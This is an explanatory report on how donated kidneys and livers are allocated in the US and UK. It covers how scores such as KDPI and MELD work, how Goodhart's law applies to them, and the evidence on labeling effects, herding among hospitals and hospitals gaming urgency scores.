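# Proxy targets and unintended incentives in algorithmic organ allocation

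## How donated organs are matched to patients

Organ allocation is how a health system decides which patient receives an organ from a donor who has died. There are never enough organs. In the United States, about 100,000 people are waiting at any given time, most of them for a kidney, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). US hospitals performed 49,064 transplants in 2025, including 27,573 kidney transplants, and 16,550 people became donors after death, according to *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026) from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that built the national matching software.

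Nobody can know in advance how long a particular kidney will work, or how long a particular patient would live without it. Allocation therefore relies on formulas that estimate such outcomes from laboratory tests and medical records. Regulators also cannot observe good care directly, so they grade hospitals, and the organizations that recover organs, on results they can count. In both cases, someone may gain by changing the number without any change in what it represents.

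### One kidney, from donor to operating room

Suppose a woman of sixty dies of a stroke. The doctor who treated her declares the death, and no one involved in the transplant takes part in that decision. An organ procurement organization (OPO), the nonprofit that recovers organs in her region, often has to obtain her family's consent. Its staff then enter her blood type, her tissue type, and the size and condition of her organs into the matching software and request a match run, a ranked list of candidates for one organ. UNOS explains in *Is it really a list?* that patients on the "waitlist" are actually in a pool, and that the software draws up a new order every time an organ becomes available.

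Under the written policy of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN, 2024), software first removes candidates whose size or blood type rules them out and then ranks the rest. Since March 2021, kidneys have gone first to candidates at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital, according to Washington University in St. Louis. Priority depends mainly on how long a candidate's own kidneys have been failing, including time on dialysis before joining the list, as Lentine, Smith and colleagues note in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. The kidney ranking is therefore mostly a queue, with extra priority for some groups, such as children and past living donors. Which set of ranking rules applies depends on a prediction about the donated kidney, the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), a percentile that estimates the risk that the kidney will fail.

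Offers then go out in order, with time limits for responses. A hospital has one hour from the first notification to refuse or to enter a "provisional yes", which keeps its candidate under consideration without committing anyone. Once the OPO has supplied the required donor information, the hospital with the highest-ranked candidate has an hour to give a final answer. Each later hospital has 30 minutes from when its candidate reaches the top of the list. If ten of these later hospitals in a row each take the full 30 minutes and then refuse, five hours will have passed.

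An organ procurement organization (OPO) can begin offering a kidney before the recovery surgery, when the time spent on offers is harmless. After the surgery, the kidney has no blood supply, and cooling slows the damage without stopping it. Doctors call this period cold ischemia time. In 2024, 26.7% of adult kidney recipients needed dialysis in the first week after the transplant, a sign that the new kidney was slow to start working. Lentine and colleagues report that both cold ischemia times and these slow starts have increased under the policies that share kidneys over wider areas.

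A hospital can also turn down a kidney after accepting it. An unconditional acceptance is binding, but a surgeon who decides against the kidney once it arrives may release it back to the OPO, with an explanation to the OPTN. The search then resumes with a kidney that has been out of the donor longer. An OPO that fears losing the organ may skip down the list to a hospital likely to accept it. This is called out-of-sequence allocation, and it generally breaks OPTN policy. If every hospital on the match run refuses, the OPO can let them update their candidates' data and run the match again. If no hospital takes the kidney even then, it counts as non-use, meaning that it was recovered for transplant but not transplanted.

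Transplant centers vary widely in how often they accept the organs they are offered. Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist at NYU Langone Health, told the Associated Press that a large study found about a 16-fold difference between centers in how quickly a patient gets a transplant. He attributes part of this variation to surgeons' differing experience with complex anatomy and with kidneys from older, sicker donors.

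### How many kidneys go unused

In 2024, US centers left 29.3% of recovered kidneys untransplanted, up from 18.2% in 2013, according to Hart, Schladt and Snyder's *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. That was the highest rate for any organ, compared with 25.1% for the pancreas, 11.6% for livers and 1.9% for hearts. *U.S. Organ Procurement Organizations Achieve Record Organs Recovered and Transplanted in 2024* (2025), from the trade association for organ procurement organizations (AOPO), counts 9,266 untransplanted kidneys, 83% more than five years before. These figures exclude donors whose organs nobody recovered, which the registry treats separately as "nonutilization".

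In the same year, 3,743 adult kidney candidates came off the waiting list because they died, and another 4,901 because they had become too sick for a transplant. These 8,644 people can't be matched one-for-one with the 9,266 unused kidneys, because unused kidneys come disproportionately from older and sicker donors, and some would have done a given patient little good. The share of deceased kidney donors aged 50 or older also rose, from 41.0% in 2023 to 47.1% in 2024. A rising rate of non-use can reflect hospitals being too cautious about accepting kidneys, OPOs recovering kidneys with poorer prospects, or both.

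The kidney waiting list includes patients who are temporarily inactive and cannot receive offers. About 42% of adult candidates had this status at the end of 2024 or when they left the list. Three years after joining, 45.3% of the patients who joined between 2019 and 2021 had received a kidney from a living or deceased donor, 6.7% had died, 19.8% had left the list for other reasons and 28.2% were still waiting.

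### Who sets the rules, who pays and who grades

Congress created the US system with the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984. Better anti-rejection drugs had sharply increased demand, and the public worried about whether hospitals shared organs fairly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* (2025). The act established the OPTN, to which every OPO and transplant hospital must belong. Volunteer committees of doctors, patients and donor families develop allocation policy under the OPTN's board. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees the network and hires its contractors.

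UNOS was the network's only contractor for decades, but HRSA has since divided the work. In 2024, HRSA moved support of the board to the American Institutes for Research (AHA, *HRSA announces shift in organ transplant program governance*, 2024). In May 2026, it gave patient safety and compliance to a team led by General Dynamics Information Technology (HRSA, 2026). UNOS still manages parts of the network.

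Much of the money for transplants is public. A 1972 law extended Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, to younger people with permanent kidney failure. Medicare pays for both dialysis and transplants, and it covered 61.2% of the adults who received a deceased donor's kidney in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026) puts taxpayer spending on end-stage kidney disease at $52 billion a year. Hospitals finance the network through a fee for each candidate they register, which HRSA's *September 2025 Update* (2025) put at $1,036 for fiscal year 2026.

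The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) certifies transplant centers and OPOs for payment, which gives it more power over them than anyone else in the system has. In August 2026, for example, the health department moved to decertify Network for Hope, an OPO that serves Kentucky and parts of neighboring states. Mukherjee (2026), in *HHS moves to decertify organ procurement group over patient safety failures*, attributes the move to safety failures, not a poor grade.

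The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which a Minnesota research institute runs under contract with HRSA, does the statistical work. For each center, it publishes the rate at which listed patients get transplants, their death rate before transplant, and the survival of patients and grafts (the transplanted organs) in the first year after transplant. SRTR's *Technical Methods for the Program-Specific Reports* describes these measures. CMS judges OPOs on two other measures, the donation rate and the transplantation rate.

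These measures can create conflicting incentives. AOPO complains that CMS orders OPOs to supply more organs while other federal policies discourage hospitals from accepting them. AOPO represents the OPOs under pressure, so its account deserves some caution. But the conflict is plausible, because an OPO gains from recovering one more marginal kidney while the hospital that transplants it risks having a failed graft on its record.

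The United Kingdom has a simpler arrangement, with one public body, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), running organ donation and allocation nationwide. Its national kidney scheme covers all deceased donors and aims to match the life expectancy of the graft with that of the patient, according to NHSBT's *Kidney Transplantation* (2024). The numbers are far smaller, with 1,403 deceased donors and 3,592 transplants from them in the year to March 2025. At the end of December 2025, 8,275 patients were on the active list, according to NHSBT's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026), which is also the source for the donor and transplant figures.

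### Targets, proxies and four kinds of number

In this report, a target is the outcome people want, such as life-years gained or deaths avoided, and a proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for it. For example, first-year graft survival is a proxy for years of healthy life. It is available soon enough to act on, but it leaves out everything after month twelve. People also disagree about the target. Some want to save the most life-years, while others want to give priority to whoever has waited longest, and a proxy can serve one aim well and the other badly.

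Transplant systems use four kinds of number, and it matters which one is under discussion, because different people have reason to move each.

- Organ-quality scores estimate how well a donated organ will work. KDPI is the main one for kidneys.
- Urgency scores estimate how soon a patient will die without a transplant. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) does this from laboratory tests.
- Benefit scores estimate what a patient would gain, by comparing expected survival with a transplant and without one. Britain allocates livers this way.
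- Grades rate an organization, either a transplant center or an OPO, on its results.

A doctor who wants an organ for a patient has a reason to raise that patient's urgency score, even without a reward from a regulator. With grades, the regulator creates the incentive by attaching a penalty, hoping that the organization will change what it does.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it "for control purposes". The better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes. Her "target" is the proxy in this report's terms. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once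 people are rewarded for changing it.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four of the failures that wording covers. In the paper's basic setup, a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and selects the cases where M exceeds some threshold.

The regressional mechanism requires only noise. Let M = G + error, where M is the score and G is the true value. Cases with a very high M tend to have both a high G and a positive error, so G is lower than M suggests. If G and the error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, then cases that score two points above the mean have a G that averages only one point above it. A center that picks only the kidneys with the best scores should therefore expect them to do somewhat worse than the scores imply. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest of the four mechanisms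 to beat, because a statistician who knows the size of the error can shrink the estimate accordingly.

The harm from noise depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same equation and finds only a weak effect when errors follow a bell curve. If very large errors are common enough that their distribution has a heavier tail than the goal's, the relation reverses among the highest scores, where a higher score goes with a worse result.

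Extremal failure happens when a proxy is used outside the range where it worked. The proxy may have been a simplification that held only for ordinary cases, or extreme cases may actually work differently. For instance, a risk formula built on kidneys from middle-aged donors could be badly wrong about kidneys from 80-year-old donors.

In the causal case, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal, even if everyone understood that link correctly beforehand. Suppose kidneys that are placed quickly also last longer, largely because good kidneys are accepted quickly. A rule that forced fast placement of every kidney would then speed up placement but do much less to make kidneys last longer.

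The adversarial mechanism requires a second party with its own aims. That party may exploit a measure it knows the regulator will use, or it may collect a reward the regulator has offered in a way the regulator didn't intend. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second case a cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. A hospital graded on its transplant recipients' survival could raise its grade by turning away the patients most likely to die.

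### Gaming, honest response and plain error

Gaming means raising a score or grade without a matching gain in the target. It includes false reports, such as an invented test result, and real actions taken for the sake of the score. Gaming is an adversarial mechanism, whereas the others can cause harm even when everyone involved behaves properly.

Honest responses to incentives and prediction errors are both easily mistaken for gaming a proxy target. If a transplant center with a poor survival grade hires a pharmacist who catches rejection early, its grade rises because fewer grafts fail, as the regulator intended. A prediction error occurs when a formula gives a poor score to a kidney that would have worked for fifteen years, which may happen even if no one has changed their behavior in response to the formula.

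It can be hard to tell whether a transplant center is gaming its grade or responding honestly to it. Suppose a center stops listing its frailest candidates, and survival among its recipients rises. Nobody has lied, and the surgeons may sincerely believe the operations were too dangerous. They may be right about some of those patients. Whether the change counts as gaming depends on what happened to the patients the center turned away, but a grade based only on transplant recipients doesn't measure their outcomes.

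## The kidney donor score and the kidneys that go unused

Every deceased donor's kidney offered in the United States comes with a KDPI, and hospitals often refuse the kidneys with high scores. *Fixing a Mismatch*, an article on matching kidneys to recipients by age, reports that non-use is below 10% for kidneys scoring under 20% and can exceed 50% for high scores. The article also blames the use of KDPI for the loss of kidneys that might have worked. If that is right, the score has worked against one of OPTN's reasons for proposing it in 2012, which was to make better use of organs. But surgeons would often turn down kidneys from old and sick donors whatever their score, so the gap in non-use between high and low scores doesn't show whether KDPI causes the losses.

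### From eight facts about a donor to a percentile

KDPI is calculated from the Kidney Donor Risk Index (KDRI), which estimates how fast a donor's kidneys will fail in an average adult recipient, compared with those of a reference donor aged 40 without diabetes. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI)* (2024) sets out the current formula, in force since October 2024. SRTR estimated its weights with a Cox regression, a standard method for data on the time until something fails, using just over 50,000 adults who received a first kidney transplant between 2018 and 2021. Each donor characteristic adds to or subtracts from a sum, and KDRI is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of that sum.

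The guide's example is a 52-year-old donor who had high blood pressure and died of a stroke. The donor's level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, was 1.7 mg/dL. Surgeons recovered the kidneys after the donor's heart had stopped rather than after brain death, and this raises the estimated risk.

| Donor characteristic | Rule in the formula | This donor |
|---|---|---|
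| Age 52 | 0.0092 for each year above 40, plus 0.0067 for each year above 50 | +0.1238 |
| Height 183 cm | −0.0557 for each 10 cm above 170 cm | −0.0724 |
| Weight 81 kg | +0.0333 for each 5 kg below 80 kg | 0 |
| High blood pressure | +0.1106 | +0.1106 |
| No diabetes | +0.2577 if diabetic | 0 |
| Death from stroke | +0.0743 | +0.0743 |
| Creatinine 1.7 mg/dL | 0.2128 for each unit above 1, minus 0.2199 for each unit above 1.5 | +0.1050 |
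| Donation after the heart stopped | +0.1966 | +0.1966 |
| Sum | | 0.5379 |

Raising e to the power 0.5379 gives a KDRI of 1.71, so the formula puts the risk of failure at 1.71 times that of the reference donor. The next step is to divide by the median KDRI of a recent year's donors, which was 1.309 for 2023. The result, 1.31, compares this donor with a typical one. OPTN's *KDRI to KDPI Mapping Table* (2024) converts 1.31 to a KDPI of 79%, meaning that the estimated risk is higher than for about 79% of the donors whose kidneys surgeons recovered in 2023. (The guide itself prints 46% for this donor. That can't be right, because anyone riskier than the median donor must score above 50%.)

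A single entry in the donor's record can change the KDPI substantially. If the same donor had been diabetic, the KDPI would have been 95%. If the donor's diabetes status had been unknown, the software would have assigned the average chance of diabetes among the reference donors, and the score would have been 82%. Above a creatinine of 1.5, the two creatinine terms almost cancel, so a further rise barely changes the score. The OPTN kidney committee's agenda for December 2025 included creatinine's role in KDPI and a possible project to update the calculation (OPTN, 2025).

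KDPI is a rank, so it depends on the other donors as well as on the kidney. Policy requires the OPTN to replace the reference population by June 1 each year with the previous year's donors. HRSA's *May 2025* (2025) describes the effect of that year's update as small, since the donor population changes only slightly from one year to the next. Over a longer period the drift could matter, because if donors become older and sicker, the same kidney will get a better percentile. Salkowski, Gustafson and colleagues at SRTR raised this problem in *KDPI Obscures Trends in Absolute Donor Risk* (2017). The same increase in KDPI also adds more risk at some points on the scale than at others. In the table for 2023 donors, moving from 50% to 59% raises the estimated risk by about 8%, while moving from 90% to 99% raises it by about 32%.

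### What a high score can and cannot predict

Statisticians often judge such a formula by its c-statistic. Among pairs of transplanted kidneys that lasted for different lengths of time, this is the share in which the kidney with the higher risk score failed sooner. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. KDPI scores about 0.60. OPTN calls the score only moderately predictive and warns against using it to separate kidneys that differ by a few points.

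The missing information about the transplant itself apparently doesn't account for the score's weakness. Adding tissue matching, cold time and the type of procedure to the older formula raised the c-statistic only from 0.596 to 0.601. Other factors, such as the recipient's age and diagnosis and the hospital's care, determine much of how long a kidney lasts. Both kidneys from a donor also get the same KDPI, even if one is injured.

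For large groups, the score separates better kidneys from worse ones. Among single transplants from 2012 to 2022, OPTN estimated that 80.0% of kidneys with a KDPI of 20% were still working after five years, compared with 60.6% at a KDPI of 90%. OPTN counted a patient's death as a failure of the kidney and did not adjust for differences among recipients. HRSA's *Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) Guide for Clinicians* notes that kidneys with a KDPI above 85% have tended to go to higher-risk patients, so the difference for any one patient may be smaller.

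A KDPI of 90% therefore means that a kidney is riskier than most other donated kidneys, not that accepting it is worse than staying on dialysis. SRTR fitted the formula only to people who had received a transplant. To learn whether a patient should accept such a kidney, researchers would have to compare patients who accepted one with similar patients who kept waiting. HRSA expects kidneys with a KDPI above 85% to work for more than five and a half years on average, against about nine years for those between 21% and 85% and nearly eleven and a half for the best fifth. Five and a half years without dialysis could be a very good outcome for a 70-year-old facing a long wait but a poor one for a 30-year-old. HRSA advises weighing the hospital's usual waiting time, the patient's health and the chance of a living donor.

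### The rules at 20% and 85%

OPTN's *Eliminate the Use of DSA and Region from Kidney Allocation Policy* sets out four ranking sequences for kidneys, divided at donor scores of 20%, 35% and 85%. Rules that patients would notice apply at two of these cutoffs.

The system tries to give the kidneys likely to last longest, those scoring 20% or below, to the people likely to live longest. Each adult candidate has an estimated post-transplant survival score, which is also a percentile where lower is better. Candidates in the best 20% receive offers of these kidneys before other candidates, both inside and outside the 250-mile circle around the donor hospital. HRSA notes that the survival score is not used for kidneys scoring above 20%.

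Patients must consent in advance to receive offers of kidneys with a KDPI above 85%. The rule has a good purpose, since patients should know when a kidney is likely to fail sooner, but it draws a sharp line through a gradual scale. In the table for 2023 donors, the 85% band ends at 1.416 times the median donor's risk. A donor at 1.42 is above the cutoff, with an estimated risk less than 1% higher. OPTN advises in its guide against treating every kidney above some cutoff as equally bad, but "high KDPI" has become a common name for everything above 85%.

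### Three tests of the label

A labeling effect would mean that hospitals refuse a kidney because of its score or category when they would otherwise have accepted it. This could happen without anyone gaming the system. Of the four Goodhart mechanisms, it would be closest to the causal one, because publishing a prediction would change what happens to the kidney.

Before KDPI first appeared on offers on March 26, 2012, hospitals already classed donors more crudely, as "standard criteria" or "expanded criteria", the second group being older or less healthy. Bae, Massie and Segev (2015), in *Discard of Kidneys at the Margin*, compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The share of kidneys that went unused barely changed, from 18.1% of 28,636 to 18.4% of 28,999 (18.3% in the later journal version). It did not change significantly in any band of the score, including the riskiest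 5% of kidneys, where it rose from 69.0% to 71.6%.

Bae and colleagues did find a change among kidneys that the two systems labeled differently. Among kidneys that were "standard" under the old system but had a KDPI above 85% under the new one, non-use rose from 46.2% to 50.7%. After adjustment, the odds of non-use were 1.42 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.89). Among kidneys that were "expanded" but had a KDPI of 75% or less, non-use fell from 23.2% to 19.1%, though that change could have been due to chance.

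These groups were small. The first contained 627 kidneys in the later period, so a rise of 4.5 percentage points amounts to about 28 extra unused kidneys out of more than 5,300. The estimate from the adjusted odds is about 55. The apparent gain among kidneys with the better new label was about 37. So the new score may have shifted some refusals from one group of kidneys to another without changing the total.

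However, Bae and colleagues compared a new label with an old one rather than with no label. A kidney that was both "expanded" and above 85% carried a warning in both periods. The study also ended before KDPI began to govern allocation in 2014. One result does suggest that surgeons had long been judging donors for themselves. Even before 2012, the "expanded" label had no significant association with non-use once the analysis accounted for the KDPI the kidney would have had, which hospitals were not yet shown.

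The yearly update of the reference population made a second test possible because it moved the 85% line, which ranged from a KDRI of 1.768 to 1.888 between 2012 and 2020. In *Identical Kidneys Are Discarded at Higher Rates When Labeled as High KDPI*, Crannell, Perkins and Kling (2022) examined kidneys with a KDRI between 1.785 and 1.849, which were above the line in 2015–2017 and below it in 2018–2020. Hospitals left 44.9% of these kidneys unused when they were labeled high and 39.1% when they weren't. The average donor in this range provided 0.94 transplanted kidneys with the high label and 1.11 without it.

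Holding KDRI constant removes most of the difference in donor risk, so this is better evidence than a simple comparison of high and low scores. But the label changed only once for these kidneys, so any other change between the two periods would also affect the 5.8-point gap. Better hepatitis C drugs could be one such change, because doctors were becoming less worried about the infection while the formula still counted it as a risk. However, non-use across all kidneys rose over the longer run, which would tend to hide an effect of the label rather than create one.

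Comparing kidneys from the same years avoids the problem of timing. The journal version of the study, *Deceased donor kidneys are discarded at higher rates when labeled as high* (2022), found lower use at a KDPI of 86% than at 85%, with a p-value of 0.046. This evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the other comparison. Neither comparison can separate the effect of the word "high" from the effect of the rules that apply to kidneys with that label. If fewer patients have consented to kidneys above 85%, fewer can receive an offer, and a kidney may go unused even if the label deters no surgeon.

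The third test came from a change to the formula. In October 2024, the OPTN removed donor race and hepatitis C from it, which immediately improved many kidneys' scores. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compared the year before the change with the year after. Use of kidneys from Black donors rose from 66.9% to 71.5%, while use of those from other donors rose from 70.1% to 72.1%. The extra gain of 2.6 points for kidneys from Black donors is about what a modest labeling effect would produce. Kidneys from donors with hepatitis C showed no extra gain, as their use rose by 2.2 points, compared with 2.4 points for kidneys from donors without it.

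Within most bands of the score, use of the relabeled kidneys fell. This can happen because a kidney that moves from the 70s into the 50s may be among the harder ones to place in its new band, so it can lower the average there even if its own chances have improved. He and colleagues credit the overall gains for these donors mainly to the kidneys moving into different allocation sequences, but they caution that other regulations also changed that year.

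### How much non-use the label could explain

About 15% of donors fall above the 85% line because the score is a percentile. If the label raised non-use by 5.8 percentage points for every kidney in that group, the full gap that Crannell, Perkins and Kling found near the cutoff, it would account for about 0.9 points of the 29.3% of kidneys that went unused in 2024. That is roughly 3% of non-use, or some 275 kidneys a year. Each of them might have mattered a great deal to somebody, but the other 97% of non-use would need another explanation.

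The score may also discourage hospitals from using kidneys that score below 85%, which this estimate leaves out. Even if the same 5.8-point effect applied to every kidney, including the best ones, the label would explain only a fifth of non-use.

The timing is also evidence against a large effect. The share of kidneys above 85% stays almost fixed by design, but non-use rose by about 11 percentage points between 2013 and 2024. Non-use then fell in 2025, although the line was still in place, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). US hospitals were also refusing such kidneys long before KDPI existed. *Can only histological evaluation determine the allocation of ECD kidneys?* cites a registry analysis in which 5,139 of 12,536 expanded-criteria kidneys, or 41%, went unused between October 1999 and June 2005.

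### When one refusal leads to another

A hospital far down the match run knows that every hospital ahead of it has declined the kidney, but it usually doesn't know why. Economists call it herding when people set aside their own judgment because of what others have done, and herding can be entirely rational.

Suppose that half of all kidneys are good, that each hospital's own assessment is right 70% of the time, and that a hospital accepts a kidney only if it is at least 60% sure that the kidney is good. The first hospital judges a certain kidney to be bad and refuses it. The second judges it to be good but infers the first hospital's opinion from the refusal. The two opinions cancel, leaving the chance that the kidney is good at 50%, so the second hospital also refuses. The third knows that the second would have refused whatever its own assessment, so it learns nothing from that refusal and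 faces the same choice as the second. All five of the first five hospitals would therefore refuse the kidney even if hospitals two to five each judged it to be good, although the five assessments combined would put the chance at about 93%.

Zhang (2009), in *The Sound of Silence*, looked for this pattern in one Texas procurement region, using 9,384 decisions about 275 kidneys. On average, a kidney was accepted at the 34th patient. Zhang also compared 58 pairs of kidneys from the same donor. The kidney accepted sooner was accepted at the 30th patient on average, and the other at the 45th. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because sorting each pair by which kidney was accepted first guarantees a gap even if every decision was independent, and one kidney of a pair may have had damage that the other did not.

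Zhang's statistical model is stronger evidence. It accounted for tissue match, cold time and the option of waiting for a better kidney, and it fitted the decisions best when Zhang assumed that patients and their doctors took earlier refusals as a sign of a poor kidney. The alternative assumption, that everyone in the queue knew of some defect missing from the data, fitted significantly worse. Zhang then simulated the effects of different arrangements.

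| Simulated arrangement | Refused, should have accepted | Accepted, should have refused |
|---|---|---|
| Each patient ignores earlier refusals | 3.89% | 7.94% |
| Each patient sees earlier refusals but not the reasons | 10.08% | 0.82% |
| Each patient also learns earlier patients' private assessments | 1.33% | 1.41% |

Based on these numbers, when doctors see that others refused a kidney but not why, they turn down more good kidneys but also accept fewer bad ones. Sharing the earlier doctors' assessments would greatly reduce the number of good kidneys refused without leading doctors to accept many more bad ones. The sample included only kidneys that someone eventually accepted, so it can't directly show how many went unused because of herding.

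De Mel, Munshi and colleagues (2019), in *Herding in Quality Assessment*, doubted that Zhang could fully separate herding from the tendency of poorer kidneys to travel further down the list. They used British liver and kidney offers from 2006 to 2015 and compared decisions made at the same position in the queue, after refusals by different hospitals. In one test, they examined the decisions of the third hospital in line. If the second hospital had just followed the first, its refusal would add no new information, so its skill at judging organs should affect the third hospital's decision less than the first hospital's skill does. The data fitted that prediction. In the model built on these results, hospitals set aside their own assessment in 54% of kidney decisions and 66% of liver decisions.

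The harm was much smaller than those percentages suggest. Non-use was only about 10% higher than it would have been if every hospital's assessment had been public. At a non-use rate of 30%, roughly the British figure for kidneys at the time, the difference is less than three percentage points. If hospitals had ignored one another's decisions, they would have used far more organs, but many of the extra organs would have been bad. The British queue rarely ran past eight hospitals, so herding may do more harm on the longer American lists. Doval, Echenique and colleagues (2024) also found herding in lung offers from a large US procurement organization, where patients often refused lungs they would otherwise have accepted.

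Herding can extend the label's harm beyond its direct effect on any one surgeon. A KDPI of 86% might lead only the first hospital to refuse a kidney, and later hospitals might then react to that refusal. The 5.8 points already include the effect of any such chain, because the comparisons of non-use count what finally happened to the kidney.

A published score could also weaken herding, because later hospitals could judge an organ by more than earlier refusals. De Mel and colleagues simulated giving every British hospital a risk index for organ quality and found that non-use would fall substantially and the accepted organs would be better. The simulation favors the index, because the researchers also used the index to estimate which organs were good. Even so, while a score may lead hospitals to waste some organs, they might waste more without one.

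### Biopsies and hours on ice

US hospitals often examine a sliver of a donated kidney under a microscope before deciding whether to use it. They look mainly for glomerulosclerosis, scarring of the tiny filters that clean the blood. *Degree of Glomerulosclerosis in Procurement Kidney Biopsies from Marginal Donor Kidneys* followed 22,006 kidneys that all carried the same "high" label, a KDPI above 85%. Hospitals left 33.6% unused when up to 10% of the filters had scars, 68.9% when 11–20% did, and 77.4% when more than 20% did.

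The biopsy may not explain all of that spread, since a kidney with heavy scarring may have other visible problems. But it is a plausible reason for many refusals, and it is itself a doubtful proxy. *Can only histological evaluation determine the allocation of ECD kidneys?* reports that scarring does not appear to predict later kidney function accurately. *Trends in Usage and Outcomes for Expanded Criteria Donor Kidney Transplantation* calls the usefulness of these biopsies controversial, but suggests that biopsies and readings from preservation pumps may have helped surgeons choose better kidneys. If the doubts about biopsies are right, some of the kidneys that people say went unused because of KDPI were refused because of a different weak measurement.

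The effect of cold time is harder to separate from other factors. A kidney that ten hospitals have refused is suspect because of the refusals, and it has also spent hours on ice while they decided. In Zhang's Texas data, kidneys with more cold time were, if anything, more likely to be accepted. Zhang suggests this is because doctors reject hopeless kidneys at once and deliberate over borderline ones, so the result is weak evidence of how delay affects a given kidney. Since 2021, wider sharing has meant that a procurement organization may have to deal with more hospitals for each organ. *Increasing Discards as an Unintended Consequence of Recent Changes in United States* (Mohan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) links that change to the rise in non-use. Hospitals may also refuse kidneys for fear of a poor survival grade.

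Potluri and colleagues have studied the Kidney Allograft Survival Index, an alternative to KDRI that may predict more accurately. In comments quoted by ConsultantLive, they suggest that the index could help doctors identify the kidneys most likely to fail in a particular recipient, but that the overall rate of non-use might stay the same.

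## Urgency scores and how hospitals respond to them

Transplant centers can influence urgency scores because the scores describe their own patients. A center runs the tests, chooses the treatment and files the report, and its patient moves up the list if the report makes the patient look sicker. By contrast, a center can't change a donor's age, so it can do little about a poor KDPI except accept or refuse the kidney.

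A center that wants a higher rank for a patient can report false data, such as dialysis that never took place. It can give a real treatment partly because it raises the patient's priority. Or it can ask a review board for an exception, a higher rank than the standard rules allow, by arguing that those rules understate how sick the patient is. Reporting false data is gaming, but a treatment or an exception request may be gaming, good medicine or some of each.

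### Intensive care as a sign of urgency

Before 1997, US livers went to patients according to hospital status and time on the waiting list, as *Worse Outcomes Associated With Liver Transplants* recounts. From 1998 to 2002, UNOS also used the Child-Turcotte-Pugh score, which combines blood tests with a doctor's judgment of symptoms such as confusion and fluid in the abdomen. Under those rules, people with chronic liver disease qualified for Status 2A, their most urgent category, only if they were in intensive care and likely to die within about a week.

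Intensive care is a reasonable sign of urgency as long as doctors reserve it for patients who need it. But the hospital decides whom to admit, and an insurer usually pays. A center with rivals nearby had an extra reason to admit its own patients to intensive care, since a liver they missed could go to a competitor's patient.

*Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) examines what happened after this rule ended on March 1, 2002, when intensive care stopped counting toward a patient's rank. The use of intensive care among liver patients fell, and it fell most in areas where several centers competed for the same livers. The new rules also changed which patients received livers, which could explain some of the overall drop. That change does not easily explain why the drop was larger where there was more competition, so at least some of the earlier intensive care was probably used to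 raise patients' priority.

In the best-known legal case, Raymond Pollak, a transplant surgeon at the University of Illinois, sued as a whistleblower. Federal prosecutors alleged that three Chicago hospitals had exaggerated how sick some liver patients were in the late 1990s, including by putting them in intensive care without medical need. The government treated this as false billing, because public insurance had paid for the care. In 2003 the University of Illinois agreed to pay $2 million, the University of Chicago $115,000 and Northwestern Memorial about $24,000. None admitted wrongdoing. The settlements show that the rule was open to abuse, but not how common the abuse was, because they covered only three hospitals in one city.

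### A score made of blood tests

MELD replaced these categories in 2002. According to *Changing Dynamics in Liver Allocation*, it relied only on measurable medical criteria, namely three blood tests. Bilirubin is a pigment that a failing liver doesn't clear, and the international normalized ratio (INR) measures how slowly blood clots. The third test is creatinine, the kidney measure that also enters KDPI. The original formula is:

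MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and bilirubin and creatinine are in milligrams per deciliter. Any value below 1 counts as 1. Creatinine counts as 4 if it is above 4 or if the patient has had dialysis at least twice in the past week. The result is rounded to a whole number and ranges from 6 to 40.

For example, a patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1 scores 4.15 + 4.54 + 0 + 6.43, which rounds to 15. In an early study of patients on the US list, Russell Wiesner and colleagues found that about 6% of those scoring between 10 and 19 died within three months, compared with about 20% of those scoring between 20 and 29. Researchers first fitted the formula to patients having a procedure to relieve pressure in the veins around the liver, so nobody's place in a queue had depended on the numbers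 at that point.

Laboratory values appealed to policymakers because a machine produces them, an auditor can check them, and they don't depend on which ward the patient is in. William Parker, a Chicago intensive-care doctor who has studied heart allocation, said in UChicago Medicine's *Hospitals given latitude to select heart transplant candidates* that hospitals have much less discretion under MELD than under the heart rules. They still have some, because blood thinners raise the INR and strong diuretics can raise creatinine without the liver getting any worse. Both drugs have ordinary medical uses, so an auditor can't tell from a high value why a doctor prescribed them.

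OPTN has revised the score twice. It added blood sodium in 2016, after research linked very low sodium to a higher risk of death. MELD 3.0, in use since 2023, adds the protein albumin and the patient's sex, partly to correct a disadvantage for women.

Deaths on the US liver waiting list fell by only a few percent in MELD's first year, according to an analysis by Richard Freeman and colleagues. The number of livers from deceased donors rose by about 10 percent that year, which would have reduced deaths under almost any system for ranking patients.

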